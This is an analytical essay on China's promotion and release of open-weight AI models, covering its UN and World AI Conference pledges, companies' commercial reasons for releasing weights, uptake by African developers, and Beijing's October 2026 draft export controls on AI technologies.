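Chinese companies have made substantial progress towards the open release that Wu called for, and by late 2026 they supplied the strongest open-weight models in the world. The Chinese government encouraged these releases, but in October 2026 it proposed export controls that would give it some control over future ones. To help developing countries, China has sponsored a UN resolution, founded an international organisation and made several pledges, but there is much less evidence that help has arrived, apart from the models themselves.

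### What the government has promised

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity building (helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to develop and use AI). More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, so its aim was hardly controversial. Such resolutions do not bind governments, so each country could still decide what help to give.

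A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan supported cross-border open-source communities but endorsed the free flow of technical resources only if they were not sensitive. Neither the Initiative's open-source clause nor Wu's reported remarks had included that condition.

Xi spoke at the same conference on 17 July 2026. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he wanted to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He said China would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-powered weather-warning system, and would set up AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the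 Arab League.

These pledges are more definite than anything in the Initiative, because anyone can later count the trainees and the countries. They are also modest, since 5,000 places over five years is 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. The weather system may be very useful, but permission to use it is different from receiving its code or weights. It is too early to judge whether China has kept the pledges, less than five months after the speech.

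At the conference, 29 countries also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier. The bank mainly offered finance, whereas the new organisation mainly offers access to models, many of which countries could already download. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, found the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at technology governance bodies, but she wanted to see a broader range of countries join before believing it was gaining traction.

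An open-source AI community was proposed in September 2026 for the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil. It would combine open release with help for developing countries, two ideas that were separate in Wu's reported remarks.

Xi followed his line on open source by saying that AI must stay secure and controllable. For that reason, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with some observers who took the line as proof that China would keep releasing models whatever the risk. Webster also traces the phrase "open source and openness" to China's national AI plan of 2017, which predates today's language models. Beijing therefore preferred open source before the chip controls, although it later made open source part of its case against them in the Initiative.

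### A safety argument for openness

In February 2025, at a panel before the AI summit in Paris, Fu Ying argued for open source on safety grounds, whereas Wu's reported case was about equality. Fu, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, was by then an academic at Tsinghua University. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she said open source gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the big companies' lack of transparency made people nervous.

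Bengio, who was on the same panel, repeated his objection from Bletchley that criminals could misuse open models. But he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in the Chinese assistant DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

Fu was describing tools whose workings everyone can see, but most of China's open models are only open-weight, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) notes. Researchers can test such a model freely, but they can't check its training data, and its billions of weights are much harder to inspect than source code. Open weights help safety research, as Bengio's concession suggests, but less than the comparison with open-source software implies.

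Fu no longer held government office, and her argument does not seem to have become the official one. According to the foreign ministry's summary of Xi's speech, he recommended open source to promote innovation and discussed safety separately, in terms of laws, monitoring and emergency response.

### From borrowing models to supplying them

When Wu spoke at Bletchley, China had a lot to gain from AI that others released openly. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese developers had started by building on Meta's Llama and its architecture. China's shift to sharing its own models became obvious in January 2025, when DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a capable model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Developers around the world now also adapt Alibaba's Qwen models.

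Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, and published its weights eleven days later. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index, compared with 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

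Other measures put Kimi K3.1 Pro further behind. Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on how models perform in real users' tasks, placed it first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days after closed models open-weight models reach the same scores. On 3 December 2026, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

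DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is more pessimistic. Cheung and Wang report that he told investors in May that China had only five percent as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. His figure and Raschka's are compatible, because benchmark scores compare finished, public models, not the capacity to train the next ones.

American companies now use these models too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that startups and large firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs saw this as a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). In 2023 Beijing was complaining that others denied it technology.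 Its Ministry of Commerce has since pointed out that nearly 200 American startups asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models.

However, not every release meets the standard of open-source terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, required the largest commercial users to display the model's name in their products. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models was much more restrictive. It did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, so people there could download the files but had no permission to use them. Tencent may have wanted to avoid foreign regulation, but a licence that excludes whole countries is hard to reconcile with making AI "available to the public".

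### Policy or business?

Companies released these models and had commercial reasons to do so. Z.AI kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, told an interviewer that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind, because it showed that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from related services. He also said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.AI had to be open to enter that market.

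The chip shortage gives companies another reason to publish their models' weights. Webster notes that a developer with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware. The developer gains users and a reputation without supplying all the computing power, but it gives up some revenue.

Cheung and Wang nevertheless describe China's support for open weights as a "calculated strategy". Published weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to leading models, which may weaken Nvidia's hold on the market. They also let Chinese banks, ministries and the military run a model offline on confidential data, and no supplier can cut them off. The state benefits from this, but that doesn't show that it caused the releases.

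The timing of Chinese companies' model releases suggests that the government has mostly not acted on its position. Beijing called for open source in October 2023, but Z.AI kept its flagship model closed until a competitor's success made openness look profitable. ByteDance still keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has released most of the Qwen family but held back Qwen 3 Max, and Chinese media reported a dispute within the company between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted revenue. ByteDance and Alibaba are two of the country's largest technology firms, and they would be unlikely to hold back their best models if the government were directing companies to release them.

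State policy better explains why the releases continued. Webster points out that Beijing could have stopped them and evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. So the government permitted and praised a practice that companies had adopted largely for their own reasons. That makes the practice less secure than Xi's speech might suggest. In the DigiChina forum, Schaefer notes that larger models cost more to train, so Chinese firms are increasingly tempted to close them and charge for access.

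### Do the models reach developing countries?

Open models have reached some developers in poorer countries. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, finds in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026) that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models for practical reasons such as cost, access and control over what they build. She reports that Qwen has more than 150,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, compared with 83,000 for Google's models. Those totals are worldwide, and her evidence on Africa consists of examples, so it can't show how common such use is there.

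Her main example is Sunflower, a multilingual language model that a Ugandan developer built on Qwen 3. If Qwen 3's weights had not been published, the developer would have had to train a model from scratch or rent one whose owner decides how far customers may adapt it. This is the kind of benefit one would expect from the Initiative's claim of an equal right to develop AI.

For newer work, however, the same developer chose Gemma, Google's open-weight model. Its smaller versions cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run and fit on a phone. They can also learn to handle speech as well as text, which matters where many people read poorly. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and would switch if American companies offered something better.

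The Ugandan case also casts doubt on a political hope in Beijing. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang cite, argues that countries using China's open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. The Ugandan developer changed suppliers when its needs changed, though a single case is weak evidence.

The strongest models are also the hardest to run. 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. That is too large for a single consumer graphics card. Someone in Kampala has the same right to download the model as someone in California, but without a cluster of servers, they will have to pay a company to run it. A small model that works on an ordinary phone may do more for equal access, even if it ranks far lower on benchmarks.

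Developers like the one in Uganda therefore also need affordable hardware, as well as speech data and tools for local languages. The training places Xi pledged could help with skills, and the regional centres might help with applications. The official summary of his pledges does not mention computing power.

### Beijing's own export controls

Ten days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The talks covered both proprietary and open-weight models, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). The Straits Times reported that officials also discussed tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026).

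On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, including some used in large models, AI agents and computing clusters, to its list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed the change, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Wu was vice minister of science and technology when he called for open release at Bletchley.

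The draft would still allow open release. It would exempt technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for new open-source exports of listed technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television described the licensing of open-source releases as automatic.

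Even an automatic licence changes the government's role, because companies must apply to the authorities before they publish. Catherine Thorbecke argues in a Straits Times opinion column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that Beijing is not shutting off the outflow but is making clear that it can. That seems right. The power is most useful before release, since Beijing cannot recall published weights.

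The ministry's reasons resemble the American ones that Beijing has long criticised. It cited national security, the risk of losing control over technologies, and AI that generates malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and said the revision targeted no particular country. China has thus accepted that a state may withhold advanced AI on security grounds, so its objection to American controls is about how far such measures should go. It can fairly reply that its draft favours open-source release and leaves most AI technologies freely exportable.

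The draft's outright bans seem to protect Chinese secrets more than they protect foreign users. They cover the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government affairs or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A test of whether a model is dangerous would have to assess its capabilities, regardless of whose data it was trained on.

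Some Chinese scholars have proposed rules closer to such a test. Huang Li wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make components of chemical or biological weapons. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control at a roundtable convened by a court in May 2026. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to register it. Frontier technology would be subject to export controls and a security assessment, and the state would generally keep the most sensitive technology closed.

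Beijing made registration compulsory for certain technology transfers on the day it published the draft list, before the list was final. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the process for open release and overseas licensing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, so the new system did not prevent the release of China's strongest open model. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. In early December it was still unclear whether the ministries had adopted a final version, or whether the licensing of open-source releases would remain automatic as the models improved.
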